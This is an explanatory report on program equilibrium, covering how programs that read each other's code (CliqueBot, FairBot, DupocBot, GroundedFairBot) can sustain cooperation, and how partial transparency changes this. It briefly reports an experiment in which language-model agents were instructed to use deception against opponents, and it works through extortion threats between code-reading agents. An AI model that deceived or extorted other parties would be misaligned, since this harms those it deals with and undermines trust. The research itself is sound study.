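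Caspar Oesterheld, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described a version of the prisoner's dilemma in an interview with Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, in which each player either gives the other $3 (cooperating) or takes $1 for themselves (defecting). Mutual cooperation pays each player $3, and mutual defection pays each $1. If only one player defects, the defector gets $4 and the cooperator gets nothing.

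Submitting a program solves the problem of follow-through, because the program's code makes it reward or punish even if its owner would no longer see any point in doing so. The owners don't need an unusual decision theory, since an owner who follows CDT can see that submitting a different program would change what the other program reads, and therefore what it does. Only the link between the two running programs is acausal, since neither program's output affects the other's.

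### Cooperating only with an exact copy

Tennenholtz's program for the prisoner's dilemma just compares two texts. Later writers call it CliqueBot:

```
CliqueBot(opponent):
    if the opponent's code is identical to this code:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

If both players submit CliqueBot, the texts match and each player gets $3. If one submits anything else, the texts differ, CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets at most $1. Neither has a reason to switch, so cooperation is stable even though the game is played only once.

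This arrangement fails if the texts differ at all. Oesterheld pointed out that an extra space is enough to break it. Rewording the rule as "if the programs differ, defect; otherwise cooperate" also breaks it, even though the meaning is the same. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A programmer could add a list of other acceptable programs, but would have to work out in advance which ones to include.

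Players who can talk beforehand can agree on the text of a program, but agents without contact would have to write the same text independently, character for character. This is plausible only if they are already copies of each other.

### Cooperating on proof

Barasz and colleagues wanted a program that could work out for itself whether another program was worth cooperating with. They called it FairBot:

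```
FairBot(opponent):
    if there is a proof that the opponent cooperates with FairBot:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        defect
```

FairBot looks for its proof in a formal system such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. Arithmetic can express facts about programs because every program can be coded as a number. If the system proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so no program can exploit it.

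When FairBot meets another FairBot, both cooperate, but this result is much less obvious. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so it seems that neither can go first, and that both searches should fail and both programs should defect. Critch (2016) reported in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that he had seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists try to predict the outcome without a hint, and that all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

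The explanation is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement *P*, if a formal system can prove "if *P* has a proof in the system, then *P* is true", then it can prove *P* itself. The system can therefore prove the quoted statement only when it can also prove *P*, which is surprising because the quoted statement looks like a harmless expression of confidence in the system.

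For the two FairBots, let *P* be the statement that both cooperate. The argument then has four steps:

1. Suppose *P* has a proof. Then there is a proof that each FairBot cooperates with the other.
2. Each FairBot would find the proof about the other and cooperate, so *P* would be true.
3. Steps 1 and 2 follow from the code alone, so the system can prove "if *P* has a proof, then *P* is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove *P*. Both searches therefore succeed, and both programs cooperate.

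Löb's own proof uses a sentence that refers to itself, which logicians know how to construct in arithmetic. Here that sentence, *L*, would be "If *L* has a proof, then both FairBots cooperate." Suppose *L* has a proof. The system can check that proof, which establishes the "if" part of *L*, and then combine it with *L* to get a proof that both FairBots cooperate. The FairBots would act on that proof and cooperate. So if *L* has a proof, both FairBots cooperate. That is what *L* states, so this reasoning proves *L*, and both FairBots cooperate without either having to wait for the other to move first.

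Real programs cannot search through infinitely many proofs. Critch therefore proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two programs that search only these proofs still cooperate if their length limits are high enough. The programs can have different limits and come from different programmers. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) called the limited version DUPOC, for "defect unless proof of cooperation", but it is now usually called DupocBot.

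They also studied its mirror image, CupodBot, which cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent will defect. Two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot sounds more generous because it cooperates by default. The proof by Löb's theorem still works with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, so here the self-fulfilling prophecy is mutual defection. Oesterheld advises having a program look for a proof of the good outcome.

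Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, worked out how these and other programs play against each other and checked the results in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. With a high enough limit on proof length, the moves are as follows, with the move of the program on the left first (C for cooperate, D for defect):

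| | Always cooperates | Always defects | DupocBot | CupodBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Always cooperates** | C, C | C, D | C, C | C, C |
| **Always defects** | D, C | D, D | D, D | D, D |
| **DupocBot** | C, C | D, D | C, C | D, C |
| **CupodBot** | C, C | D, D | C, D | D, D |

The outcome of a match between DupocBot and CupodBot had been an open problem. Duclaux and colleagues solved it by noticing that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Suppose DupocBot found a proof that CupodBot cooperates with it. Swapping the words would give a proof that DupocBot defects against CupodBot. But DupocBot would cooperate after finding its proof, which is a contradiction. So DupocBot's search fails and it defects. CupodBot's search fails for the same reason, so it cooperates and gets nothing. The programs' owners could read both programs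 in full and still fail to predict this result.

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, and so passes up an extra dollar. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with it and that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but defects against an unconditional cooperator because that program fails the second condition.

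### Where proofs run out

Programs that rely on proofs tolerate extra spaces and unfamiliar programming languages, but they need to be able to analyse an opponent's code, not just read it. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, noted that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, even when all its parameters are visible. FairBot would find no proof that such an opponent will cooperate, so it would defect even if the network would have cooperated.

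Too low a limit on proof length causes similar failures. In an example from Critch and colleagues, a CupodBot limited to proofs of ten characters cannot prove that a program that always defects will defect, so it cooperates. A limit of a billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, would be ample. But their simple search method goes through every possible string in alphabetical order, and with an alphabet of 30 symbols there are about 590 trillion strings of ten characters. A usable program would need a much better way of finding proofs.

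It can also be hard to prove that another program's search will *fail*. For example, a program might search for a proof, up to some length limit, that it will defect. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It can't find one, because it would then cooperate and the proven statement would be false. So the search fails and the program defects, which makes the statement true but unprovable within the limit. Duclaux and colleagues used this example to show that proving a search failed can require a longer proof than the search allowed.

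DupocBot may be unable to prove that another program will cooperate if that program cooperates only because its own search for a proof has failed. Duclaux and colleagues built a program that looks for a proof that its opponent is CupodBot before deciding, and cooperates with every program except CupodBot. It cooperates with DupocBot, but whether DupocBot cooperates in return depends on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs.

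Oesterheld and Filan both treat the proofs partly as a metaphor for well-founded beliefs about the other agent. They hope that something like Löb's theorem still holds when the agents have good evidence instead of proofs, but neither claims to know this.

### Simulating the other program

A program could also just run the opponent and copy its move. But if both players submit a program like this, each runs the other, which runs the first again, and neither ever answers. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, fixed this by adding a small probability, ε, of cooperating without looking:

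```
GroundedFairBot(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        cooperate
    otherwise:
        run the opponent against GroundedFairBot
        copy the opponent's move
```

Suppose that ε is 5% and both players submit this program. The first usually runs the second, which usually runs the first, and so on. Each new program in the chain has a 5% chance of cooperating at once, which ends the chain. The chain ends with probability 1. Its average length is 20 programs, and the chance that it exceeds 100 is about 0.6%. The last program cooperates, the one that ran it copies that move, and so on back up the chain, so both players' programs cooperate every time.

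Oesterheld compared this to tit for tat, the strategy of cooperating in the first round of a repeated game and then copying the other player's last move. The simulations act as imaginary earlier rounds. An opponent can't cooperate in the simulation but not in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

A player who submits a program that always defects gains $1 but reduces GroundedFairBot's chance of cooperating from 100% to ε, at an average cost of $3 × (1 − ε). Defecting therefore pays only if ε is more than two-thirds. A smaller ε makes GroundedFairBot cooperate with defectors less often, but it also makes the chain longer, with an average of 100 programs when ε is 1%. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) proves that two of these programs also cooperate in equilibrium when their values of ε differ, so the players don't have to agree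 on a value.

This method works even if nobody understands the opponent's code, as long as the program can run it. The main problem is running time. Simulating a ten-line program twenty times is trivial, but simulating an AI that deliberates for hours before each decision is not. And if the opponent never stops running, neither does the program simulating it. Tennenholtz avoided this by allowing only programs without loops, and Cooper and colleagues by allowing only programs that halt. Critch and colleagues argue that proofs could take less computation than simulations if the search starts with hypotheses that resolve the circular dependence between the programs, as the FairBot proof does.

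Adding a third player makes the running time much longer. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, each simulation starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average. When ε is 5%, that average is 1.9, so the tenth level alone contains about 600 simulations on average, and the process may never end.

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which simulating just one opponent at random doesn't help. Players 2 and 3 can each either give everyone 3 or take 8 for themselves. Player 1 can do nothing, take 3 from player 2 and give it to player 3, or do the reverse. If everybody cooperates, each gets 6. If player 2 defects, it gets 11. It still gets 8 if one of the other players punishes it, so defecting is worse than cooperating only if both do, which leaves it with 5. But players 2 and 3 can punish each other only by defecting, so if player 1 simulates player 2 and sees it defect, player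 1 can't tell whether player 2 defected unprovoked or was punishing player 3.

In their solution, each program first chooses how many imaginary rounds came before the present one. It then simulates all the programs in those earlier rounds, controlling the random numbers given to them so that each runs as if it were in an earlier round. The number of rounds falls with every level of simulation, so the process ends, and each program can determine which program defected first.

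If the programs share a source of random numbers, this method can sustain any achievable outcome that gives every player strictly more than the others could limit them to. Without a shared source, it still works in games where each player's move changes everyone's payoff by a fixed amount, as in the example. Cooper and colleagues proved that in other games, simulation alone cannot reach every outcome that CliqueBot's method of comparing texts can. Exactly which outcomes it can reach is an open question. Agents without contact would also have to take their shared random numbers from something they could all observe.

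### Almost any bargain can be stable

All three designs can sustain mutual cooperation, but program games have many other equilibria. Tennenholtz proved that a version of CliqueBot can support any outcome that the players can reach by randomising independently, provided that each player gets at least what they can guarantee themselves. This is the most a player can secure when everyone else is trying to minimise that player's payoff, and in the simple prisoner's dilemma it is $1.

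Oesterheld described a lopsided case to Filan. One player's program cooperates 60% of the time and the other's 100% of the time, and each program defects if the other player submits anything but the agreed text. The first player averages $3.40 and the second $1.80. Even the second does better than the $1 they would get by refusing, so neither player has a reason to switch. The first player's program could cooperate as little as one-third of the time, which would give the first player about $3.67 and the second exactly $1.

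In *A commitment folk theorem* (2010), Kalai, Kalai and colleagues proved a stronger result for two players. They considered commitment devices in general, meaning anything that chooses a move for its owner based on the other player's choice of device. Examples include a program and a lawyer with a known way of dealing with other lawyers. Each player can also decline to use a device.

A device has to respond to the other device itself, not to the move it produces. Kalai and colleagues illustrate why with two shops that each advertise a price $50 lower than any competitor's. No pair of prices can make both advertisements true.

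They explain their theorem with a two-player game. Each player gets 2 if both fight and nothing if both give way. If only one fights, that player gets 10 and the other gets nothing. Each can guarantee at least 2 by fighting. Tossing a coin to decide who gives way would give each an average of 5, but there is no trusted third party to toss it. If the players randomise independently, the best equal result is only 3.125 each on average.

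To solve this, each player's device includes a number between 0 and 1, a proposed lottery and a fallback move. If the proposed lotteries match, the devices add the two numbers, drop any whole-number part and use the result to draw the outcome. With a 50:50 lottery, a result below one-half might mean player 1 fights and player 2 gives way, and a higher result the reverse. As long as one player picks their number at random, the other can't bias the draw. If the proposed lotteries differ, both devices fight, so a player who changes their proposal gets no more than 2.

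This construction does not favour a fair lottery. An 80:20 lottery is just as stable as the 50:50 one, even though it gives one player 8 on average and the other 2, and the second player could have got as much by fighting. Kalai and colleagues proved that, for any two-player game with finitely many moves, a single set of devices can support every achievable division that gives each player at least their guaranteed amount.

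The guaranteed amount can be much less than a player would have had if the two had never met. Suppose we add a move to Oesterheld's game that lets player 1 spend $1 to destroy $100 of player 2's money. Player 1 submits a program that takes its usual $1 if player 2's program cooperates unconditionally, and otherwise destroys the $100. Player 2's best reply is to cooperate unconditionally and get $0, because any other program would lose them at least $99. Player 1 gets $4, the most the game offers. This is a program equilibrium, and player 1 pays nothing for the threat because the program never carries it out.

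Full visibility makes the target completely responsive, in the terms of the previous section. The target complies only if the threatener would carry out the punishment, so the objection from bluffing does not apply. But a pair of CliqueBots is still an equilibrium of the enlarged game. If player 2 has submitted CliqueBot, player 1 cannot gain by switching to the extortion program, because CliqueBot would defect. Full visibility makes both extortion and resistance credible, but it does not determine which the players will choose.

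Kalai and colleagues compare the players' problem to choosing from an enormous stack of contracts in an estate agent's office, where a deal takes effect only if both parties sign the same one. They thought that people who could talk would probably manage this, but found it hard to imagine without communication. Agents bargaining acausally cannot communicate, so even if they could read each other perfectly, they would still need some way to settle on the same bargain. If one side's program is already fixed when the other side chooses, the first side has effectively picked the contract. This advantage drives the commitment races described earlier.

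Evolution might favour cooperation in some settings. Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations of eight programs, including DupocBot and CupodBot, in which programs that earned more became more common. There were equilibria with full, partial and no cooperation, but every simulated population ended up cooperating fully. About 96% did so under a different assumption about the matches the researchers could not settle. This is encouraging, but none of the eight programs was built to extort an uneven split. The result also depends on repeated trial and error, which two agents making a single deal do not have.

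### Language models as players

Until recently, nearly all work on program games was theoretical. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether large language models could play these games. They first gave twelve models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

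The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, answered correctly for 87.6% of the programs. It still scored 84.2% when the researchers replaced every name in the code with meaningless text, so it was not just recognising labels such as "tit for tat". Models that did not reason by default improved greatly when told to think step by step. Mistral Small, for example, went from 40.2% to 79.7% on the original code. All the models did worse on programs that made random choices.

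The researchers then had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs to play each other. Each pairing had ten runs of ten stages. At each stage, the model could read its opponent's program from the previous stage before writing a new one. The new programs then received each other's code and played ten rounds of either the prisoner's dilemma or a game of collecting coins on a grid. The instructions told some agents simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped.

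The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents. They and the simple maximisers exploited the cooperative agents only moderately. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the average payoffs to calculate which types would spread through a population. In the coin game, the simple maximisers took over. In the prisoner's dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive one were both stable.

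These results provide little evidence about one-shot deals, because the agents played repeatedly and could reward or punish earlier moves. Their programs examined the opponent's code most at the first stage and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma, they settled on simple strategies similar to tit for tat, which can be played without reading code.

The reading test is more relevant, but its question was easy, most of the programs were short, and even the best model was wrong about one program in eight. Those models are now well out of date. In 2026, Duclaux and colleagues used agents built on Anthropic's Claude models to write most of their 159,000 lines of Lean, including proofs of how pairs of programs would play. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) suggests using language models to interpret an opponent's code approximately, which would reduce the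 need for formal proof. Language models can therefore help an agent understand another program written in ordinary code. Understanding another language model is harder, since its behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

### What full visibility assumes

The designs differ in how they use the other program's code, but they all depend on the same conditions:

- **Both programs exist in a fixed form.** There has to be a definite text for each side to read, and neither owner can change theirs after reading the other's. An owner who could do that would wait for a cooperative program and then look for a way to exploit it.
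- **Each program sees the other's true code.** A partial or blurred view is not enough for the results in this section, and neither is a perfect view of code that will not actually run.
- **There is enough computation.** CliqueBot needs very little, but only works with copies. FairBot needs an opponent that it can prove things about and enough time to find the proof. GroundedFairBot has to be able to run its opponent, often many times over.
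- **The owners know all of this.** A player who thinks that nobody will read their program has no reason to submit anything but one that always defects. They also need to know what the other side can do and what it values, or they can't tell which deals would leave both better off.

Two companies that publish the code of their trading programs could come close to meeting these conditions. The last one is especially hard to meet for agents with no contact. Each has to obtain the other's code without receiving it from the other, and know that the other has done the same. If either thinks the other can't see its program, it has the same reason to defect as in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, even if both programs are fully visible.

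## Agents that know each other only in part

Most agents fall somewhere between two programs that can make a deal stable by reading each other's code and two strangers in separate rooms who have no information about each other. The philosopher David Gauthier called a player transparent if others can see all of its intentions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks people are transparent, but they predict one another often enough to be at least "translucent". Firms and governments may be easier to read than individuals because they often have to deliberate in public.

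Gauthier argued that translucent people do well to become constrained maximisers, who cooperate with those they expect to cooperate in return and defect against everyone else. One difficulty is that people who visibly intend to cooperate may still fail to do so. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, also argued that Gauthier's case holds only for a single person joining a population of simple rule-followers, not for a population of rational choosers.

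### The chance of being noticed

The simplest estimate of how much visibility is enough comes from Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*. They consider a player who intends to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma and is tempted to defect. Cooperating costs the player *c* and gives the other player *b*. Let *m* be the chance that the other player will cooperate if nothing alarms them, and *s* the chance that they would notice the change of plan and defect in response. Then:

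- cooperating is worth *m* × *b* − *c*;
- defecting is worth (1 − *s*) × *m* × *b*.

Cooperating is better if *s* × *m* × *b* exceeds *c*. In the game that Oesterheld described to Filan, where cooperating gives the other player $3 and defecting gives the defector $1, *s* × *m* must exceed one-third. A player who is sure of the other's goodwill should cooperate if the chance of being noticed is above one in three. If the other player is only 50% likely to cooperate, that chance must be above two in three. In the million-dollar version from the start of this report, *s* × *m* need only exceed 0.1%. The product *s* × *m* is the other player's responsiveness, so the condition closely resembles the follow-through inequality for threats and promises.

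The formula depends only on the player's beliefs, so, as Capraro and Halpern point out, what the other player would really do makes no difference. They use the model to explain why people cooperate with anonymous strangers in laboratory games, where players can't detect each other's intentions. They suggest that people carry over a habit from everyday life, where others often can detect their intentions, and cite experiments in which liars overestimated how easily others could detect their lies. Someone who overestimates how easily others can detect their intentions can therefore have what looks like a good reason to cooperate even when nobody can detect them.

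### Programs that receive a belief

A more detailed model has to specify what each side can see. Duclaux and colleagues modified the program game so that each program receives a belief about the opponent's program instead of its code. Both players choose from the same finite list of programs, which they both know. When one player submits a program, the other player's program receives a probability for every program on the list. It might receive 70% for DupocBot, 20% for a program that always cooperates and 10% for one that always defects. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief each submitted program produces.

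If the map always assigns 100% probability to the true program, the game is the fully visible one from the previous section. If the map produces the same belief whatever the other player submits, the programs get no information about each other, and choosing a program amounts to choosing a move in the ordinary game. Every other map lies between these extremes.

Each program then needs a way to act on an uncertain belief. In the experiments below, it works out whether it would cooperate with each candidate, then adds up the probabilities of those it would cooperate with. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed threshold, which the researchers call its caution. With the belief above, a version of DupocBot would count the first two candidates, for a total of 90%. It would cooperate at a caution of 0.8 and defect at 0.95.

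This makes DupocBot less safe, because a defector can now exploit it by resembling a cooperator closely enough.

### Deviations that nobody can detect

Duclaux and colleagues proved a theorem about when partial information is useless. A player has undetectable deviations if it can make any move it wants by swapping its program for one that the opponent can't tell apart from the original. More exactly, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive and every possible move, there must be another program that makes that move on that belief and produces exactly the same belief in the opponent.

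The theorem states that if both players have undetectable deviations, the only stable outcomes in pure strategies are those of the ordinary game. (In a pure strategy, a player submits one definite program instead of picking one at random.) The proof is short:

1. Take any stable pair of programs. Call player 1's move *x* and player 2's move *y*.
2. Find the move that would pay player 1 the most against *y*. Player 1 has a lookalike program that makes this move.
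3. If player 1 submits the lookalike, player 2's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *y*. Player 1 now gets the most that anyone could get against *y*.
4. The original pair was stable, so this switch cannot have been an improvement. Therefore *x* was already a best reply to *y*.
5. The same argument shows that *y* was a best reply to *x*. Two moves that are best replies to each other are an equilibrium of the ordinary game.

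If two moves are an equilibrium of the ordinary game, two programs that make those moves regardless of their beliefs are also stable. In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting is the best reply to any move, so mutual defection is the ordinary game's only equilibrium. It therefore remains stable at every level of transparency, including full visibility, although better information can also make cooperation possible.

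The theorem still holds when the players know a great deal about each other, provided that none of it bears on what the other program will do. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to a 1979 result by the economist Bengt Holmström. An employer can improve a contract by tying pay to an extra signal only if the signal carries information about the worker's effort that the final results don't already show.

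The restriction to pure strategies matters because the definition guarantees a lookalike for only one belief at a time. A player facing an opponent who picks programs at random might need a single lookalike that makes the right move on several beliefs, and such a lookalike may not exist.

### What Alice has to see in Bob

In the earlier example, Alice knew Bob's source code exactly. Suppose instead that she has only a rough description of him, which fits a Bob who carries out his threats and promises as well as it fits one who does not. Even a logical decision theory then gives Bob no influence over her, because her model of him is the same whichever version he chooses to be.

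Duclaux and colleagues also prove a one-sided version of the theorem, in which a player whose deviations are undetectable must be making a best reply in any stable pair. If Alice pays, Bob's best reply is not to reward her, which saves him 10. So Bob never keeps a costly promise in a stable pair of pure strategies.

Threats are a little harder to rule out. If Alice is certain to pay, Bob never has to punish her, so a real threat and a bluff both earn him 100. The theorem allows this arrangement because not punishing is a best reply to being paid. But if there is even a 1% chance that she will refuse, making the threat real lowers Bob's average payoff by 0.1 and gains him nothing, because she would be just as likely to refuse a bluffer. If Alice works this out, she should expect him to be bluffing. So when deviations are undetectable, promises fail completely and real threats remain possible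 only against a target who never refuses.

Bob also has to be able to tell whether Alice refuses. If he can't, the one-sided theorem applies to her, and her best reply to anything he does is to keep her money.

Alice therefore needs to know whether Bob punishes people who refuse, and that one fact would be enough if it were reliable. Without it, she might know what hardware Bob will run on, what language his programmers will use and what he will want, and still be unable to tell the version that punishes from the version that bluffs, since both are AIs that wish they had existed sooner.

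She could try to establish that fact by testing a copy of Bob on sample cases. But Duclaux and colleagues note that if an opponent sees how a player's program behaves only on certain test inputs, the player can deviate on every other input without being detected. The tests are informative only if Bob cannot distinguish them from the real decision.

### Watching a commitment through noise

The theorem covers changes that leave no trace. Economists have found that changes that leave a faint or unreliable trace can be just as damaging. In the standard model of commitment, one player moves first and a second player sees the move and responds, so the first player can gain by committing to a tough position. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, showed that even slight noise in what the second player sees eliminates this advantage.

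The reason is that in a pure equilibrium the second player already knows what the first will do, so they attribute any surprising signal to noise and ignore it. The first player can foresee this, so they gain nothing by committing and do best to choose their best move against the response they expect. For example, if Alice is already convinced that Bob is bluffing, a noisy signal that he will punish won't change her mind.

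A later paper, *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, shows that Bagwell's conclusion depends on considering only pure strategies. His game always has another equilibrium, in which players randomise, and when the noise is small this equilibrium is close to the one with perfect observation. If the first player's move is uncertain, the second player has a reason to use the signal. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* reports an experiment on four versions of a similar game that differed in signal quality. The results for experienced players did not support Bagwell's prediction.

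Bagwell's second player can reconsider after seeing the signal, whereas the programs in this section follow a rule that their owner fixed in advance. This is why noise does much less harm in some of the results below. A rule such as "defect if the signal is bad" still deters cheating when a bad signal is probably a mistake, as long as the player applies the rule anyway.

### How much transparency eight programs needed

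To find out how cooperation depends on the amount of information, Duclaux and colleagues took the eight programs from the population simulations described earlier and varied what each could see. The programs play a prisoner's dilemma in which a lone defector gets 3, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 0 and a lone cooperator gets −1. This is Oesterheld's game with a dollar subtracted from every payoff. Alongside DupocBot and CupodBot were six simpler programs:

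| Program | What it does when it can see the opponent |
|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | Always cooperates |
| **DefectBot** | Always defects |
| **TitForTatBot** | Copies the opponent's move against CooperateBot |
| **DBot** | Does the opposite of the opponent's move against DefectBot |
| **OBot** | Cooperates only if the opponent cooperates with both CooperateBot and DefectBot |
| **EBot** | Defects if the opponent cooperates with DefectBot; otherwise cooperates if the opponent cooperates with CooperateBot or with a program that mirrors its opponent |

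The researchers blurred each program's view in two ways, both of which give the most weight to programs close to the true one. For the behavioural signal, the distance between two programs is the number of the eight possible opponents that they treat differently. DupocBot and TitForTatBot, for example, differ against only two, OBot and CupodBot. For the syntactic signal, it is the number of edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's, relative to the length of the longer one. For both signals, a candidate's weight is proportional to e^(−*d*/*T*), where *d* is its distance from the true program and *T* controls the blur. All the weight falls on the true program as *T* approaches zero, and all eight programs get equal weight if *T* is infinite.

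To put the two signals on a common scale, they measured transparency as the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that the signal removes. This runs from 0, where the signal reveals nothing, to 1, where it identifies the opponent. With eight equally likely programs, a transparency of 0.14 leaves about as much uncertainty as a choice among six equally likely programs. A transparency of 0.48 is equivalent to a choice among about three, and 0.66 to a choice among about two.

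The experiment went through every transparency level from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, at nine levels of caution. At each point the researchers computed all the equilibria. They also repeated the population simulations, starting from random mixtures of programs. For the six highest levels of caution, full cooperation first became stable at these levels of transparency:

| Caution | Behavioural signal | Syntactic signal |
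|---|---|---|
| **0.5** | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| **0.6** | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| **0.7** | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| **0.8** | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| **0.9** | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| **1** | 1 | 1 |

More cautious programs need more information to cooperate, and the shift to cooperation is surprisingly abrupt as transparency increases. With the behavioural signal and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 is mutual defection. At 0.48 there is also a fully cooperative equilibrium. Mutual defection is still an equilibrium there, but every simulated population ends up cooperating fully.

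Below the thresholds, populations nearly always ended in mutual defection. The exceptions were three narrow ranges with the behavioural signal, such as 0.34 to 0.37 at a caution of 0.9. In these ranges, the populations cycled endlessly among four programs, and about a fifth of encounters were mutually cooperative.

The caution rule accounts for much of this abruptness. As the view sharpens, the weight on acceptable opponents rises smoothly, but the program's move stays the same until that weight reaches the required level, then changes completely. Every program in a given run had the same level of caution, so differences in caution could not make the change more gradual. In the last row of the table, programs that require certainty reach it only at full transparency, because the weighting formula gives every candidate at least a little weight until the view is perfect.

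### Why the thresholds do not transfer

Even within the experiment, the transparency threshold depends on both the signal and the level of caution, so these results don't show that Alice generally needs to resolve about half of her uncertainty about Bob. The syntactic signal has a lower threshold than the other signal at a caution of 0.5 and a higher one at 0.8.

Two invented examples show that one signal can carry more information than another but be less useful for cooperation. Suppose the eight programs form four pairs of twins, and each program always makes the opposite move to its twin. If the players can tell which pair they face but not which twin, transparency is 0.67, because the signal settles two of the three yes-or-no questions needed to identify a program. But every player has undetectable deviations, so by the theorem no pair of programs can sustain cooperation in pure strategies.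 Now suppose that one of the eight is CliqueBot, and that a program can learn only whether its opponent is CliqueBot. Transparency is only 0.18, but two CliqueBots cooperate and neither owner gains by switching programs.

The results also depend on which programs are on the list, as Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge. It has only eight entries, and both players know all of them. The players' beliefs are never badly wrong either, because the true program always gets at least as much weight as any other. Someone wondering about a stranger, or about an AI that nobody has built, has no complete list of candidates, so "half the uncertainty" has no definite meaning. They can also be confidently mistaken. The researchers describe a large gap between these toy programs and large neural networks.

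The clean thresholds also depend on the unsolved mathematical question about proof length mentioned in the previous section. It affects two pairings, DupocBot with DBot and with EBot, and the figures above assume one answer. Under the other answer, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but at the higher levels of caution, cooperation is also stable in separate ranges of low transparency, with gaps between them. A little more information could then destroy a cooperative arrangement. The qualitative finding still seems likely to hold: partial information can be enough, and agents who demand more certainty need more of it.

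### Seeing only how alike two agents are

Agents that have never met may not have a list of possible opponents. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2022) shows that agents can cooperate with much less information. In its model, each owner submits a policy, and before acting, each policy receives a single number measuring how different the two policies are. A mediator might supply the number, or the agents might notice that the same code base produced them both.

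Their main example uses Oesterheld's game again. Each policy is a threshold, and the true difference between two policies is the gap between their thresholds. Each policy receives this difference with a random amount between 0 and 1 added. It cooperates if the result is no greater than its threshold, and otherwise defects. If one owner submits 0.5 and the other 0.75, the gap is 0.25, so the first policy cooperates a quarter of the time and the second half of the time.

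If both owners submit 1, both policies always cooperate, and this is stable. Suppose one owner lowers their threshold to 0.9 to defect a little more often. The stricter threshold and the new gap of 0.1 both reduce that policy's cooperation, from 100% to 80%. Only the gap affects the other policy, whose cooperation falls to 90%. On average, the first owner gains 20 cents by defecting more and loses 30 cents because the other policy also defects more. In general, lowering one's threshold slightly reduces one's own cooperation twice as much as the other side's, so cooperation is stable if what each player gives is worth at least twice as much to the recipient as it costs the giver.

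The owners have to choose the same threshold. Any matching pair between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium, including two policies that cooperate only 40% of the time and two that always defect. If one owner submits a threshold of 1 and the other 0.5, the first policy cooperates half the time and the second never does. A threshold of 1 is the natural choice because it is best for both, but agents without contact would have to see this independently.

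The shape of the noise matters more than its size. If the random amount is ten times as large, the owners can use thresholds ten times as large and get the same result. But if there is no upper limit to how different two identical policies might appear, full cooperation is never stable. With bell-shaped noise and a benefit exactly twice the cost, the policies can cooperate at most half the time.

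Oesterheld and colleagues also proved a general theorem. With a suitable measure of difference, policies that receive only this number can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what they can guarantee themselves. Full visibility allows essentially the same outcomes. A measure with two values is enough. It is 0 if both owners submit the agreed policies and 1 otherwise, and each policy punishes when it receives a 1. This works like CliqueBot, except that the policies are given the result of the comparison instead of making it themselves. If the number is always the same, the only equilibria are those of the ordinary game, as one would expect from the theorem on undetectable deviations.

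The freedom to pick the measure brings back the problem of choosing among many possible bargains. A second theorem narrows the choice when the measure tracks similarity. The game has to treat both players alike, and each player's move has to change each payoff by a fixed amount. The measure must also treat the players alike, and it must never rate a policy as closer to a different policy than to its own copy. A player must also be able to make any move while looking as different as possible from the other player. Under these conditions, an equilibrium pays both players the same if no other equilibrium is better for one player and at least as good for the other. Roughly, a player who was getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy and do better. Lopsided deals like the 60:100 split that full visibility allows are therefore not among the best equilibria.

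This protection disappears if the last condition fails, and the same paper gives an example that amounts to a threat. The game is a prisoner's dilemma in which each player gets 0 if both cooperate and −1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets −2. A third move hurts the other player badly and also does some harm to the player who makes it. The signal shows only whether the two policies have any move in common. One player submits a policy that defects if the policies share no move and makes the harmful move if they do. The other player's best reply is to cooperate unconditionally and accept −2, because any policy that might defect would get −4 or less. The threat leaves the victim worse off than mutual defection would, and it requires only a reliable answer to one yes-or-no question about the victim's policy.

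### Neural networks that learned to recognise their own kind

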